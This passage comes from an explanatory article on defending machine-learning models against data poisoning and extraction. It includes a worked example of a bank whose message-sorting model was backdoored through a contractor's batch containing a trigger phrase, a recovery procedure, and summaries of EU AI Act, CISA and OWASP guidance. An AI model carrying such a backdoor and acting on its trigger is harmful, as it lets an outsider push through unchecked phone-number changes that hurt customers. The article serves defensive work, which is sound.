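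The seller of a valuable model needs to link accounts as well as set quotas, because quotas cost little but mainly slow down careless copiers. Many sellers also pretrain their own models, so they need the web-data controls too. If the seller publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, so there is little left to extract.

### Provenance before training, monitors at any time

The formula leaves out timing. A developer can add a runtime monitor a month after release and protect every request from that day on. A provenance record is easy to make when the data arrives but may be impossible to rebuild a year later, after staff have merged files, removed duplicates and corrected labels. The supplier may also have gone out of business by then.

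The bank could record provenance just by adding a column with the supplier's name and the delivery date. If the bank later suspects the contractor, a clerk who takes a minute per message can recheck that batch of 400 in about seven hours. Without the column, the clerk would need about 333 hours to recheck all 20,000.

The NSA guidance goes much further, recommending that developers digitally sign each dataset on arrival and record every later change in a log that nobody can edit or delete. Before a training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data. A bank with one contractor could start with the extra column and a hash.

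The bank should also keep request logs from the first day, even if it installs the runtime monitor later, because a monitor installed in June can't examine a message from March that nobody saved.

### When poisoning comes to light after release

Suppose a clerk notices in June that a customer's phone number changed without a call-back. The bank traces the error to the odd phrase in the contractor's batch, which it added to the training data in March.

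1. Stop the harm. Staff call back about every phone-number change, whatever label the model gives it. The bank blocks messages that contain the phrase and goes back to February's model, which it still has if it followed AWS's advice on keeping old versions. February's model will be worse at sorting messages about newer products, but it predates the batch.
2. Isolate the data and keep the evidence. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* advises having a written procedure for separating affected datasets. The bank should also store copies of the poisoned model, the messages and the logs where nobody can alter them, since deleting them would destroy what an investigator needs.
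3. Find out how far it spread. The bank looks up everything the contractor supplied, including batches without the phrase, and every other model that trained on it or started from the poisoned model.
4. Look for victims. It searches the logs for the phrase, then reviews every phone-number change since March that skipped a call-back, in case there was a second trigger.
5. Retrain and test. It starts again from a model that never saw the contractor's data. Before release, it tests the new model with the phrase and variations of it.

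Fine-tuning the poisoned model further on clean messages would take less compute than retraining from scratch, but backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Retraining is practical for the bank because its training set is small.

A company that has spent months pretraining a model may have no clean version to go back to, because the poisoned documents appeared throughout the data. But after discovering the backdoor, it knows what the backdoor does and can write training examples that directly oppose it, as Souly and colleagues did. The company could try this while blocking the trigger at runtime, though it couldn't be sure it had found the only backdoor. If it has published the weights, it also has to warn everyone who downloaded them, because it can't recall the copies.

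### What the law and official guidance expect

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both kinds of attack (the text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, so they need a recovery plan as well as a detector.

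Article 15 sets no detection rate and doesn't rank the attacks. A developer of a high-risk system can use the priority rule to decide what to buy first, but can't leave out poisoning defenses just because the rule ranks monitoring higher. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the technical standards that will explain how to comply.

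The EU postponed the deadlines in 2026 mainly because those standards are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, sets the new deadlines. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the obligations now apply as follows.

| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
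| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The changes Cooley describes don't alter Article 15's list of attacks, but they take AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and leave it to the EU's separate machinery law. A system lawfully on the market before its deadline doesn't have to meet the new obligations until its design changes significantly. The bank's message sorter probably isn't high-risk, but a model that scores loan applications is likely to be.

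The 2025 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners is voluntary and deals mostly with data. It does not appear to have been revised since, and ExecutiveGov still cites the original in its 2026 article on defence AI. The guidance's advice on hashes, signatures and provenance remains sound, but two of its other recommendations are outdated or were too simple from the start.

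The agencies suggest adding clean training data until it outnumbers the poison, but only when there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that dilution is unreliable in those cases. The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs over time. They suggest that a slow decline in performance is probably drift and that an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack, but a backdoor may cause neither.

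OWASP revised its list in August 2026 and kept prompt injection first. Data and model poisoning moved from fourth to fifth and now includes attacks on fine-tuning, according to Invicti. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption, which is excessive use of a model and includes copying it through queries, rose from tenth to sixth. To prevent unbounded consumption, OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests per user.

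Practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of OWASP's ranking, and the incident data determine the rest. The ranking therefore reflects the general concerns of people who build and defend language-model applications, many of whom use a model that somebody else trained. For them, putting prompt injection above poisoning agrees with the priority rule. A project that fine-tunes on contributions from strangers has a different risk. If it followed OWASP's order, it would install a monitor first, even if its own numbers resembled those in the last column of the worked example.
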